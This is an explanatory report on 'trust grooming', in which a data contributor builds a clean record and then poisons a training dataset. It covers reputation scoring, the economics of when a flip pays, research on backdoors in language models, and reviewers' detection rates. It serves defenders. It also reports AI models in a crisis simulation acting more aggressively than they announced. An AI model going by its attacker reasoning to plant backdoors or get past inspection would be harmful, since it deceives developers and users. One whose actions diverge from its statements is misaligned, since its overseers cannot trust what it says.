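CAPEC, MITRE's older catalogue of general attack patterns, has the opposite gap. Its entry on open-source libraries (CAPEC-538) covers people who contribute to somebody else's project, as Dana does, but it doesn't include a period of good contributions beforehand. The attacker chooses a project, plans the malicious contribution and submits it. MITRE rates the likelihood of this attack as low, and its typical severity and required skill as high. Those ratings are for malicious code and don't carry over directly to data. Writing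 a flaw that even an expert would miss takes more skill than mislabelling an email.

A security team would therefore have to consult both catalogues, because only ATLAS covers the slow building of trust and only CAPEC covers the contributor. The gap also affects the defences, because MITRE links its main controls for training data, which include cleaning the data and recording its provenance, to data poisoning but not to reputation inflation or rug pulls. Another control is to verify a file's checksum, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. This catches tampering by outsiders but not a poisoned file released by the rightful publisher, because the fingerprint will match.

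MITRE also recommends that defenders put controlled poisoned records into a pipeline like their own to see whether anyone notices. To test for trust grooming, the phishing volunteers would have to send those records through an account that is already on light review, because a test from a new account would measure only how well they check newcomers.

ATLAS also grades each technique by how far it has got in practice. Rug pulls have the top grade, "realized", which means real attackers have used them. Reputation inflation and poisoned datasets have the grade below, "demonstrated". The rug-pull grade covers every kind of AI component, including tools and software packages, so it is not evidence that anyone has carried out a rug pull with a dataset.

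### What makes the strategy rare

The most obvious constraint is how long the attack takes. With a 59 per cent chance of getting past the sample, an attacker in Dana's position needs 1.7 attempts on average, or about 90 weeks if each failure means starting again under a new name. Running several identities at once shortens the wait, but it multiplies the work and gives the volunteers a chance to notice that the contributors resemble each other.

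The attacker also can't be sure the payload will reach a model. The 46 per cent chance for a flip after a year is only the chance of reaching the dataset. Each company may then remove duplicates, drop emails that its current filter flags as suspicious, or train on a different selection. Dana can find out whether the attack worked by sending a message containing the phrase, but an attacker who can't query the poisoned model might never know.

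The risk to the attacker also depends on the identity they use. An anonymous volunteer who is caught loses only an account, but a data vendor could lose its business and face a lawsuit. Stealing an established identity saves the time needed to build a record, although MITRE notes that the real owner may get a notification when someone else uses it. An attacker who wants to stay anonymous therefore has to find pipelines that grant a lot of trust without much proof of identity. Volunteer projects often work this way, as do some crowdsourcing sites.

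An attacker who can post comments on crawled pages, or buy an expired domain that a dataset still points to, has little reason to spend a year labeling emails. Trust grooming becomes attractive when a pipeline blocks these easier routes and screens newcomers carefully but checks established contributors less. As defenders get better at screening strangers, they should expect a larger share of the remaining attacks to come from contributors they trust.

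It is hard to say how rare the strategy is, because an attacker who has not yet submitted poisoned data has done nothing detectable, and one who gives up before then looks just like a helpful volunteer who lost interest.

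## What does a clean record prove about the next submission?

A clean record shows that a source can do good work, and for most sources it is a fair predictor of more good work. It is weaker evidence that the source intends to keep doing good work. How much weaker depends mostly on whether the source would already have benefited from cheating, and whether anyone would have noticed.

### The Beta score

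Many reputation systems turn a record into a single number. One of the best known comes from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, who wanted buyers in online markets to be able to judge sellers they had never met. In its simplest form, on a scale from 0 to 1, it is:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

Here "good" and "bad" are the numbers of good and bad past dealings. The added 1 and 2 keep the score from jumping to an extreme on little evidence. A newcomer starts at 0.5, one good dealing raises that to 0.67, and seven good dealings and one bad one give 0.8. The name comes from the beta distribution, which statisticians use to describe what they know about an unknown probability, and whose average is the score.

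The phishing volunteers could score batches of emails in the same way. A source with 200 good batches would score 201/202, or 0.995, a forecast that the next batch will almost certainly be good. If every later batch is bad and the volunteers recognise each one, the score takes 22 bad batches to fall below 0.9 and 201 to fall below 0.5, which is nearly four years at one batch a week. A program that set scrutiny from the score alone would wait that long, though no volunteer would.

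ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, trace the problem to the formula's assumption that a source has one fixed probability of behaving well, like a weighted coin. Under that assumption the order of events doesn't matter, so 20 bad batches in a row after 200 good ones count the same as 20 scattered over four years. They note that many researchers consider this a serious limitation, since even an honest device can switch between working normally and refusing requests.

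A trust groomer breaks the assumption more thoroughly than a faulty device does. A coin's chance of landing heads doesn't depend on how many heads anyone has counted, but Dana chooses the week of the flip based on her estimate of how well the volunteers think of her.

### Forgetting old behaviour

The usual fix is a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1. Before adding each new batch, the system multiplies the old counts of good and bad ratings by this factor. With a factor of 0.9, a batch counts for 0.9 of its original weight after one more batch and about 0.35 after ten. Jøsang and Ismail worked through the example of a source with 25 good ratings followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, their formula gives the source a neutral score, 0.5 on the scale used here. With a factor of 0.9 it gives 0.14, which reflects the source's recent record much better.

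With a factor of 0.9, 200 good batches produce a good count of almost exactly 10 and a score of 11/12, or 0.917. It then takes seven recognised bad batches to bring the score below 0.5, rather than the 201 needed without the factor.

Forgetting also helps a source recover after misbehaving. Once its score has fallen just below 0.5, it needs 31 good batches to return to 0.9, compared with 1,617 if the system forgets nothing. This comparison makes forgetting look a little worse than it is, because without forgetting the same seven bad batches would have lowered the score only to 0.96.

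Forgetting also makes a long record less valuable. The two counts together can never exceed 10, so the volunteers would never have more than ten batches' worth of evidence about anyone. ElSalamouny and colleagues point out that, in general, forgetting can make strong certainty impossible. A source with 50 good batches scores almost the same as one with 200, and a newcomer reaches a score of 0.9 after 16 good batches. An attacker therefore gains almost nothing from a clean phase longer than 16 batches, unless the volunteers also require a minimum length of service.

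Nobody has a good way to choose the factor. ElSalamouny and colleagues discuss setting it to 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is roughly the number of observations over which behaviour is expected to stay the same, so a factor of 0.9 corresponds to ten observations. They found no method for estimating *m*, and in trust grooming the attacker decides when behaviour changes. Lygizou and Kalles (2025), in *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, add that behaviour changes at different speeds, so any fixed rate of forgetting fits poorly. Usman and Lee describe a related problem in systems that group events into time steps, where long steps hide quick attacks and short steps contain too little data to learn from.

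ElSalamouny and colleagues prefer a richer model as a benchmark, in which a source moves at random between hidden states. In their example, a source in its good state has a 1 per cent chance of leaving it at each step, and a source in its bad state fails 95 per cent of the time. This model allows for a reliable source turning bad, but the chance of that is the same every week, whereas the risk from someone like Dana jumps in the week she moves to light review.

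### Bad data that nobody recognises

Every figure so far assumes that somebody recognises the bad batches as bad. When the volunteers accept Dana's poisoned batch in week 53, they record it as good, and her trust score rises from 0.9815 to 0.9818. With forgetting, it also rises, but only in the fifth decimal place.

*Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) analyses this effect for a seller of refurbished phones. When a phone is defective, the seller either admits it or lies. An admission always improves the seller's score, while a lie lowers it only if the buyer finds out and reports it. Suppose the seller lies about 50 of every 100 defective phones and buyers report one lie in five. The record then contains 50 admissions and 10 reported lies, and the score settles at 50/60, or 0.83, although the seller is honest only half the time.

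Buyers who know that they catch one lie in five can correct for this by multiplying the reported lies by five. Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that this removes everything the seller gains from managing the score, at least when the score adjusts slowly. The seller's best policy is then either always to be honest or always to lie. The result concerns markets, but the correction also works for data if the volunteers know how often they miss a payload. Under light review they catch a payload like Dana's 41 per cent of the time, so for every such batch they find from a source, they should expect that about 1.4 others got through. This is a good reason to reread the source's older batches.

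The volunteers could avoid the inflation by counting only the emails they read. A source that mislabelled 5 per cent of every batch would then score about 0.95. That score accurately reflects average quality, which matters for most purposes, but it is almost useless against a backdoor, which depends on the mislabelled 5 per cent.

Missed payloads also limit how well a clean record can show that a contributor has not already attacked. Suppose one contributor in 1,000 is an attacker, and every attacker has already sent one payload like Dana's under light review. The volunteers would have missed it 59 per cent of the time, so about one in 1,700 contributors with clean records would still be an attacker. Months of light review with nothing found would have cut the risk by less than half. If the attackers hadn't struck yet, a clean record would not have reduced the risk at all.

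### Why an enemy tells the truth

Jøsang and Ismail observe that a good reputation is an asset its owner can cash in. They mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of the men had good ratings, earned partly by praising each other and partly through honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

In *A Theory of Credibility*, the economist Sobel (1985) models how someone decides whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can show reliability, so people become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information or doing useful work. Sobel also works out when a person benefits from exploiting that credibility. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, conclude that an enemy therefore has an incentive to behave like a friend, and that partnerships last "until someone cashes in".

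Suppose an adviser, who may be a friend or an enemy, will advise you twice. A friend always tells the truth. An enemy wants to mislead you, but you will discover any lie and ignore the adviser from then on. Misleading you is worth 1 to the enemy on the first matter and 10 on the second. An enemy who lies at once gets only 1, while one who tells the truth first and lies later gets 10. Both friends and enemies therefore start by telling the truth, so the first piece of advice doesn't show you which one you have.

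If the stakes are reversed, so that an enemy gets 10 by lying on the first matter and 1 by waiting, an honest first answer is strong evidence that you are dealing with a friend. Honesty is evidence of good faith to the extent that an enemy would have lied at that point.

Nothing follows the second round, so the enemy has no reputation left to protect. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) solves a similar two-round game by working backwards from the last round. Morris also describes a later version of Sobel's theory, by Bénabou and Laroque, in which advisers can be honestly mistaken and a bad adviser sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. That version is closer to the phishing dataset, where a wrong label might be an accident and one mistake need not ruin a contributor's reputation.

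The volunteers read everything Dana submitted in her first 26 weeks, so a payload had almost no chance of getting through, and her clean record from that period is evidence only of competence. Her next 26 weeks are somewhat better evidence, because light review gave her an opening every week. An impatient attacker would probably have used it. But an attacker who hoped to become a maintainer would have passed it up, and one who had used it successfully would have the same clean record. So the volunteers can learn very little from the 52 weeks about how she would behave with the power to change other people's labels.

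Defenders who raise a source's privileges in small steps limit their early losses, but they also give an enemy a reason to pass every early test. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that in such models trust-building typically comes before exploitation, which then destroys the trust. They study a spy who holds back secret information for a while to appear ignorant, so that the target acts more openly.

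AI models showed the same mismatch between small and large matters in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), where they played through simulated nuclear crises, each time announcing a move and then acting. At low stakes, the actions of Anthropic's model Claude matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. Once a crisis reached the nuclear level, 70 per cent of Claude's mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones were more aggressive than announced. In one scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 acted with more restraint than it had signalled for 18 turns, then struck under deadline pressure. This is weak evidence about human contributors, but opponents who judged either model by its early record would have badly misjudged its later actions.

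### When a flip pays

If discovery is certain but comes too late to stop the harm, a flip pays when its gain exceeds the value of the reputation it destroys. With a batch of data the check comes first, so the volunteers may catch the payload before it does anything. Let *G* be the gain if the payload gets through, *q* the chance that someone catches it and *V* what the reputation is still worth to its owner. The flip then pays when

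(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *V*

Suppose a data vendor earns $20,000 a month from a client and has a 2 per cent chance each month of losing the contract even if it stays honest. It can expect about 49 more months of profit, so its reputation with that client is worth about $980,000. If the client has a 41 per cent chance of catching a payload, delivering one is profitable only when the gain is above roughly $680,000. If the vendor learns that the contract will end in three months, the value of its reputation drops to $60,000 and the threshold to about $42,000, although its record is unchanged. Clients therefore have good reason to check a departing supplier's last deliveries closely.

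If the volunteers expel Dana, she loses no contract, only an account that would take about 87 hours of labelling and a year's wait to replace. The same clean record is therefore better evidence of good behaviour from an established vendor than from an anonymous volunteer. Even the vendor's record isn't conclusive, because the client can estimate *V* but usually has no idea of *G*, which could be very large if a criminal group or a government wants the backdoor.

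In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model, however, a seller who builds up a score and then exploits it does no better than one who keeps it steady, because each lie is worth about the same and there is no penalty for switching between honesty and lying. Alternating between building and exploiting a score does do better in their simulations when demand is seasonal, because a high score is worth more in the busy months. The value of poisoning training data also varies over time, since a payload is worth most just before developers copy the dataset. Ten mislabelled emails in one batch may also be worth far more than ten times one mislabelled email, so steady low-level cheating isn't an obvious substitute for building a clean record and then exploiting it.

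### Slow to gain, quick to lose

Reputation researchers worried more about on-off attackers, who cheat repeatedly. TrustGuard, a defence that Srivatsa and colleagues published in 2005, addressed the same behaviour under the name "strategic oscillation".

The standard remedy is to make trust slow to gain and quick to lose. Wu and Konstantinidis describe reputation in general this way, since people build it through long, consistent performance and one bad event can damage it. One way to do this in the Beta score is to let good batches fade faster than bad ones. The table compares three rules for a source that has sent 200 good batches. The last column shows how often an on-off attacker could send a batch the volunteers recognise as bad and still keep a score of at least 0.8.

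| How past batches count | Starting score | Bad batches to fall below 0.5 | Good batches to regain 0.9 after that | Bad batches an on-off attacker can afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 0.995 | 201 | 1,617 | 1 in 5 |
| All fade by 0.9 | 0.917 | 7 | 31 | 1 in 12 |
| Good fade by 0.9, bad by 0.99 | 0.917 | 6 | 326 | 1 in 110 |

The third rule is clearly the best against on-off attacks, but it does much less against Dana, who needs to succeed only once. A severe penalty can still deter a source that values its standing, but it can't remove a payload that nobody recognised. Hazard and Singh (2009) proposed judging reputation systems by how they react to an agent that maximises its own benefit. By that standard, the rule works well against on-off attackers but poorly against an attacker like Dana.

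### Honest mistakes and new names

Harsh rules also penalize people who mean no harm. Lygizou and Kalles point out that in networks of devices, a sudden drop in performance may come from a low battery, a malfunction or congestion as well as from malice. Human labellers get tired or misunderstand instructions.

The honest contributor from the discussion of the flip gets one label in 200 wrong. The volunteers sample ten emails from each batch, so they find a mistake about once every 20 weeks. If they count any batch with a mistake as bad, it takes 150 good batches under the third rule in the table to bring the score back to 0.9. The contributor never has time to recover, and their score stays around 0.64. Dana, who takes great care during the clean phase, scores 0.917. She scores higher than the honest contributor even under the mildest rule, so volunteers who promoted people by score would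 promote Dana, the attacker, first.

Jøsang and Ismail's system can soften this, because it allows a rating to be partly good and partly bad. If one wrong label in ten counts as a tenth of a bad batch, the honest contributor's score rises to about 0.88 under the third rule. This also helps an attacker. If the sample includes one of Dana's ten mislabelled emails and the volunteers attribute it to carelessness, her score falls only from 0.917 to 0.908.

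Forgiveness involves a similar choice. Lygizou and Kalles describe a scheme for energy trading that punishes an uncooperative participant immediately and restores trust after three cooperative rounds in a row. That suits both honest participants with a temporary fault and on-off attackers. Refusing to forgive also has drawbacks. In a model of long-run persuasion, Best and Quigley (2017) find cycles in which listeners punish a detected lie by ignoring the speaker, which hurts both sides. Volunteers who stop accepting a contributor's batches lose all the good emails in them.

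Strict scoring may make honest people less useful. Morris shows that an adviser who wants to help the listener may lie to avoid seeming biased, since a damaged reputation would make later advice less effective. If the adviser cares enough about reputation, the advice carries no information. Similarly, a contributor to the dataset who could lose three years' standing over one disputed label might stop sending real emails that look like phishing, which are the most useful examples for training a filter.

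Finally, a penalty works only if the source can't escape it. Jøsang and Ismail warn that people can shed a bad reputation by changing their name, and they assume that authentication prevents this. Many volunteer projects have no authentication. Under the third rule, a source needs 326 good batches to make up for six recognised bad ones, while a new account reaches 0.9 after 16. Any penalty longer than 16 batches therefore adds nothing against an attacker who can register again. The volunteers could make newcomers wait longer, but this would delay honest newcomers too. The alternative is to tie accounts to something hard to replace, such as a registered company or a verified identity, which many volunteers would refuse to provide.

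## How little poisoned data is enough, and would inspection find it?

A source that has earned trust still has to supply enough poisoned data to change the model, but little enough that nobody notices. Experiments with backdoors in language models suggest that a fairly small, fixed number of poisoned items is enough, and that their share of the training data hardly matters. If a fixed share were needed, the largest models would be very hard for one contributor to poison, because any one contributor supplies so little of their training text.

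### About 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models from scratch to find how many poisoned documents an attack needs. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, used models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio, so the smallest got 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

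Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. If the backdoor worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during training. They used perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

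With 250 documents the increase exceeded 200 at every size, and 500 documents also worked. The attack failed with 100. The team tested no number in between, so the threshold for this backdoor is between 100 and 250 documents.

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. An earlier pretraining experiment assumed an attacker who controls 0.1 per cent of the text. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length, about 620 times as many. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models train on more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but also learn more from each example, and that these two effects roughly cancel out.

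The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The team trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a prompt contained a trigger, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At each size, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the backdoor to work more than 80 per cent of the time. That was 5 to 9 per cent of the smallest set and less than a tenth of one per cent of the largest. The training settings made more difference than the amount of clean data. One of these settings, the learning rate, controls how far each example moves the model. With 1,000 examples, a learning rate 16 times as high cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

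These are simple backdoors in models far smaller than today's largest. Producing gibberish or switching language is easy to learn, and nobody knows whether subtler behaviour, such as an AI agent taking a harmful action in one particular situation, needs more examples. The backdoor must also survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their German-switching models on German questions answered in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and a similar procedure almost removed it from a smaller model. But those examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a defender who doesn't know what the attacker planted has to guess what to correct.

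### Poison that arrives last

In trust grooming, the contributor submits the payload after a long run of clean data. Developers who retrain from scratch normally shuffle the whole dataset, which spreads the payload evenly through training no matter how late it arrived, as in the 72 models above. If developers instead keep updating an existing model with the newest data, the model trains on the payload last.

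Souly and colleagues imitated a late payload using published copies of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training steps. They gave each copy the same poison. Four steps of training on poison alone produced a strong backdoor in all three, so the earlier clean text offered no visible protection. However, no contributor could make several consecutive steps contain only their own documents.

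The fine-tuning results are closer to a real contributor's position. The team fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on harmless examples and on poisoned ones that taught it to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. When the poisoned examples came last, 100 or more worked very well but 20 did not, although 20 had been enough at the start of fine-tuning. The attack needed fewer late examples when less clean fine-tuning came before them. The researchers had no good explanation for this pattern. If a developer trains on data in the order it arrives, a long clean phase may therefore raise the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs.

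Clean data that comes after the poison gives more protection. In Llama, the backdoor almost disappeared after 100,000 more clean examples. In Pythia, it weakened slowly over 1,700 or more clean steps, at a rate that depended on how densely the team had packed the poison. A company that updates its phishing filter only with new emails would benefit from this fading, but one that rebuilds the filter from the full dataset every month would not, because each rebuild includes the poison again.

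### The payload as a share of a source's work

Suppose a data vendor delivers 50,000 good documents and then adds 250 poisoned ones. The poisoned documents make up about half a per cent of the total. An honest contributor who mislabels one email in 200 has the same error rate, so a client who looked only at the vendor's overall error rate would see nothing unusual. If the vendor had first sent 100,000 good documents, the share would be about a quarter of a per cent.

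A large volume of data helps the attacker by making the poison rarer, so a reviewer has to read more to find any of it. However, the 250 figure comes from whole documents in pretraining and doesn't carry over directly to labelled emails or to the small models that often filter them. Nobody has measured how many emails Dana would need, so the ten in the example is an assumption.

### The chance that inspection misses everything

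The chance that inspection misses a payload depends on three numbers:

- *f*, the share of items that someone inspects
- *d*, the chance that a reviewer recognises a poisoned item after opening it
- *n*, the number of poisoned items

A reviewer opens any given poisoned item with probability *f* and then recognises it with probability *d*, so inspection catches it with probability *f* × *d* and misses it with probability 1 − *f* × *d*. If each item's fate is independent of the others', the chance of missing all of them is

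(1 − *f* × *d*)^*n*

For Dana's batch, *f* is 0.05, *d* is 1 because the false labels are obvious, and *n* is 10. The formula gives 60 per cent. The exact figure is 59 per cent, because the volunteers always read ten emails from a batch of 200.

If a dataset contains 250 poisoned items that are hard to recognise, so that *d* is 10 per cent, reviewers who inspect 1 per cent of the data miss all the poisoned items 78 per cent of the time. The chance of missing them all falls to 8 per cent if reviewers inspect 10 per cent of the data, and to almost zero if they inspect all of it. For a delivery of 50,000 items, inspecting 10 per cent means reading 5,000, which takes about 42 hours at half a minute each.

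The more poisoned items an attacker needs, the less likely they are to all get through. With 10 per cent of items inspected and *d* at 10 per cent, the chance that every poisoned item gets through is 90 per cent for ten items and 8 per cent for 250. If Dana needed 250 emails and sent ten a week, her chance of getting them all past the volunteers would be a few in a million. Her chance would be higher if the payload were hard for reviewers to recognise, or if a promotion reduced the checks further.

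In the middle case, reviewers would catch 2.5 of the 250 on average. Those few are useful if someone uses them to search for similar ones. *SAGE* describes a program that compares unchecked images with a small set that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned. Against three kinds of attack with correctly labelled images, the program found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2 per cent of the training data. Experts need to examine each confirmed example slowly, because a quick look can miss these poisons.

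### How often reviewers recognise poison

The best measurement of *d* comes from *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), for which the researchers hired 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies. The study used 16 sets of 1,000 small images. Each set contained 100 poisoned images, and the poisoning method differed from set to set. Three inspectors examined each set, and each inspector saw only one set. They decided whether each image was clean and matched its label.

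The inspectors caught 92 per cent of the poisoned images when the attack changed only the labels, and 89 per cent when it changed both the image and the label. They caught fewer than 14 per cent when the attack altered only the image and kept the correct label, as clean-label poisoning does. They also wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the clean images, so they did little better than guessing on clean-label poison.

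False alarms make inspection less effective than the formula suggests. Suppose the client inspects a delivery of 50,000 items, 250 of them clean-label poisons, and reviewers perform as Zeng and colleagues' inspectors did. They flag about 35 of the poisoned items, but also about 4,500 clean ones. By the formula, they almost certainly catch at least one poisoned item, but nobody can tell which flags are correct. If the client discards every flagged item, about 215 poisoned items remain. That is between the 100 documents that failed in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments and the 250 that worked.

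Inspectors in a real pipeline might do worse than those in Zeng and colleagues' study, who knew they were looking for poison and worked with images of which one in ten was bad. A reviewer checking a trusted vendor's work sees far fewer bad items and has little reason to expect any. The study also used only one dataset of small images, and text may be easier or harder to judge.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass an automated safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning it behaves in harmful ways its developers didn't intend.

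The evidence is more hopeful for statistical tests that examine a whole dataset at once. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under its definition of poisoning, a successful attack must leave a detectable difference between the poisoned data and earlier clean data. The proof guarantees only a detection rate better than guessing, but the paper's test performed well on two image datasets. The test needs clean data from the source for comparison, which a trust groomer provides during the clean phase. Tests that follow a source from batch to batch rely on a similar comparison.

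That comparison fails if the reference data contains poison. Many defences start from a small "base set" that the defender believes to be clean. Zeng and colleagues tested one detector that caught 99.95 per cent of poisoned images when its base set held 100 clean images, but only 3 per cent when one of the 100 was poisoned. A defender will naturally draw the base set from the contributors with the best records, and after the flip these may include the attacker. Data from a source's early months, which reviewers read in full, is safer than its recent work.

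### When the poisoned items resemble one another

The formula multiplies the same probability 250 times, which is correct only if the reviewer's judgments of the 250 items are independent. The items in a payload are usually built on the same idea, so a reviewer who misses the problem in the first will probably miss it in the others.

The value of *d* could also be 10 per cent because one reviewer in ten knows the trick and recognises every poisoned item, while the other nine recognise none. If one person does all the reviewing, the chance of missing every poisoned item is then at least 90 per cent, however much that person reads. The three results for 250 items change from 78 per cent, 8 per cent and almost zero to 91, 90 and 90 per cent.

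A second reviewer helps in this case if the two reviewers know different things. With ten independent reviewers, each reading a tenth of the data, the chance that none of them knows the trick falls to 35 per cent. Ten copies of the same language model would be much less useful, because they would probably all make the same mistakes.

The way reviewers choose what to read can also break independence. Reading one of Dana's batches in 20 from start to finish would take the volunteers the same time as reading ten emails from every batch. But if her ten poisoned emails are all in one batch, the volunteers would miss them 95 per cent of the time by reading whole batches and 59 per cent of the time by sampling every batch, so sampling every batch is better against a sudden flip.

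Resemblance between poisoned items can also help the reviewer. An odd phrase in one email's footer means little, but a volunteer who sees it in three wrongly labelled emails has a reason to search the dataset for it. The reviewer is more likely to recognise the third such email than the first. This only works if volunteers record the mistakes they find and if people can see the feature the items share.

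### Does the attacker's own good data dilute the payload?

Dana's 10,400 good emails may not protect the filter from her ten bad ones, because clean data protects some models but not others. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, mention earlier work on preference data, the human judgements that developers use to shape a chatbot's answers. In that work, attackers failed to create a general backdoor when they poisoned less than about 5 per cent of the data. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, clean data mixed in with the poison made almost no difference. Clarke and colleagues found cases where poison that did little by itself created a backdoor once clean data was added.

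In their main experiment, the researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained only numbers and served as the poison. The same model without the instruction produced clean lists for users with other names or no name. The researchers fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on these lists and asked the copies ordinary questions in conversation.

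Copies that trained only on the 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 clean lists, the copies answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. More training on the poison alone had no effect, and 20 times as much poison without clean data produced German at most 4 per cent of the time. When the training set was fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 59 per cent with three lists in ten poisoned, and was zero when all or none were.

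German can pass through lists of numbers because a model's output carries faint traces of its habits, which another copy of the same model can pick up. The effect doesn't depend on such traces. In another experiment, the poison was 600 examples in which Michael asked for the name of a bird and got an obsolete name from an 1838 book. Trained on these alone, the models answered Michael in a nineteenth-century manner at most 10 per cent of the time. With 20,000 clean examples added, in which other users got current names, the rate rose to 72 per cent in Qwen and 77 per cent in a smaller Google model.

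The researchers explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears together with the task of continuing numbers, so training can attribute the German to either. It tends to attribute it to the task, which takes a smaller change to the model, and a habit tied to number lists doesn't show up in conversation. Clean lists rule out the task as the cause, which leaves the name. The share of the habit that appears in conversation is

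1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*_c))

*n*ₚ and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to tie the habit to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, the share is 3 per cent without clean data, 63 per cent with 5,000 closely matching clean examples and 76 per cent with 100,000. If the clean data is unrelated, the share stays at 3 per cent. This is consistent with the experiments, in which replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions removed the German completely.

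Clarke and colleagues' image experiment is the closest to Dana's mislabelled emails. They fine-tuned a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". The patch then almost always made the classifier read a 0 to 4 as a 7, with or without extra clean data. The poisoned images included no 5s, 6s, 8s or 9s, and the patch made the classifier read these digits as a 7 10 per cent of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised that rate to 61 per cent. By analogy, Dana's ten emails might be enough to create a backdoor for similar messages, and good emails in the dataset could extend it to other kinds of message.

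Honest contributors' clean emails supply the same contrast as the attacker's own, so this effect gives her no extra reason to spend a year adding clean emails. At worst for her, the clean phase may dilute the payload a little.

The evidence is limited to two small language models and one digit classifier, fine-tuned on data that the researchers built themselves. In the German experiment, the effect needed about 500 poisoned examples even with 100,000 clean ones, and it vanished in one of the models when the researchers changed the training algorithm. Adding more clean data reduced the effect again once the group of examples processed at each training step contained fewer than one poisoned example on average.

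Even so, the result means that the volunteers could train a small filter on Dana's week-53 batch alone, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a backdoored filter after merging the batch with the rest of the dataset. A better test is to train one filter on the full dataset with the batch and another without it, and try both on messages that contain whatever unusual features the batch's emails share.

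## What happens in experiments when honest participants turn malicious?

Researchers have run several experiments in which a participant builds trust by behaving well and then turns malicious. Most simulate federated learning, where clients repeatedly train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a server.

In nearly all of these tests, a participant's score falls after they turn malicious. Few of the researchers measured the damage done before the score fell, so it is harder to tell whether it falls soon enough to protect the model. None of them tested a person who contributes to a dataset, so the results apply to Dana's emails only by analogy.

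### Participants that turn on a schedule

Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019) ran an early test in *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks*, which aimed to help phone networks choose reliable clients. In their scheme, anyone who needs a model trained hires clients, rates their work and shares the ratings. Every client starts with a score of 0.5 out of 1. One simulated client did its first six tasks well to raise its score. It then worked for 30 more customers, with an 80 per cent chance of training on bad data each time.

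Kang and colleagues compared three schemes for scoring clients. Their own gives weight to how often a customer has dealt with the client, how recently, and how well it went. The second is a simpler version without those weights, and the third looks mainly at the balance of good and bad events. All three scores fell once the bad work began. Kang and colleagues' score fell most sharply at first, but the third scheme overtook it after 12 rounds. They still prefer their own because the third reacts so strongly to recent events that it penalises good clients for honest mistakes.

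Six tasks is a very short clean phase. Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2021), in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility*, simulated a longer one, with 100 clients over 500 rounds. Clients gained 0.005 points for each good update they produced and lost 0.01 for each bad one, and they could also earn points by passing on other clients' updates. Ninety clients always sent good updates, and the other ten sent bad ones 80 per cent of the time.

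In round 100, an honest client started behaving like the bad ones. Its score dropped quickly and settled near the bad clients' average around round 260. A bad client that reformed in round 100 reached the honest average around round 360. Trust therefore took longer to gain than to lose, as reputation researchers recommend, but losing it still took about 160 rounds.

The longest clean phase is in *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (Thottungal Valapu, Saha and colleagues, 2024), which simulates the trade in computer chips. A seller's score rises by the price of each good sale and shrinks by a fixed proportion for each defective part. The researchers then divide this score by the one the seller would have had with no defects. One group of sellers made 500,000 sales with a defect rate of 0.1 per cent, then another 500,000 with a rate of 0.15 or 0.2 per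 cent. By the end, their scores were about the same as those of sellers who had the higher rate from the start.

Thottungal Valapu and colleagues conclude that turning malicious brings no long-term advantage. This is reassuring for markets where sellers want to stay in business, but an attacker who plans to leave after one delivery doesn't need a long-term advantage.

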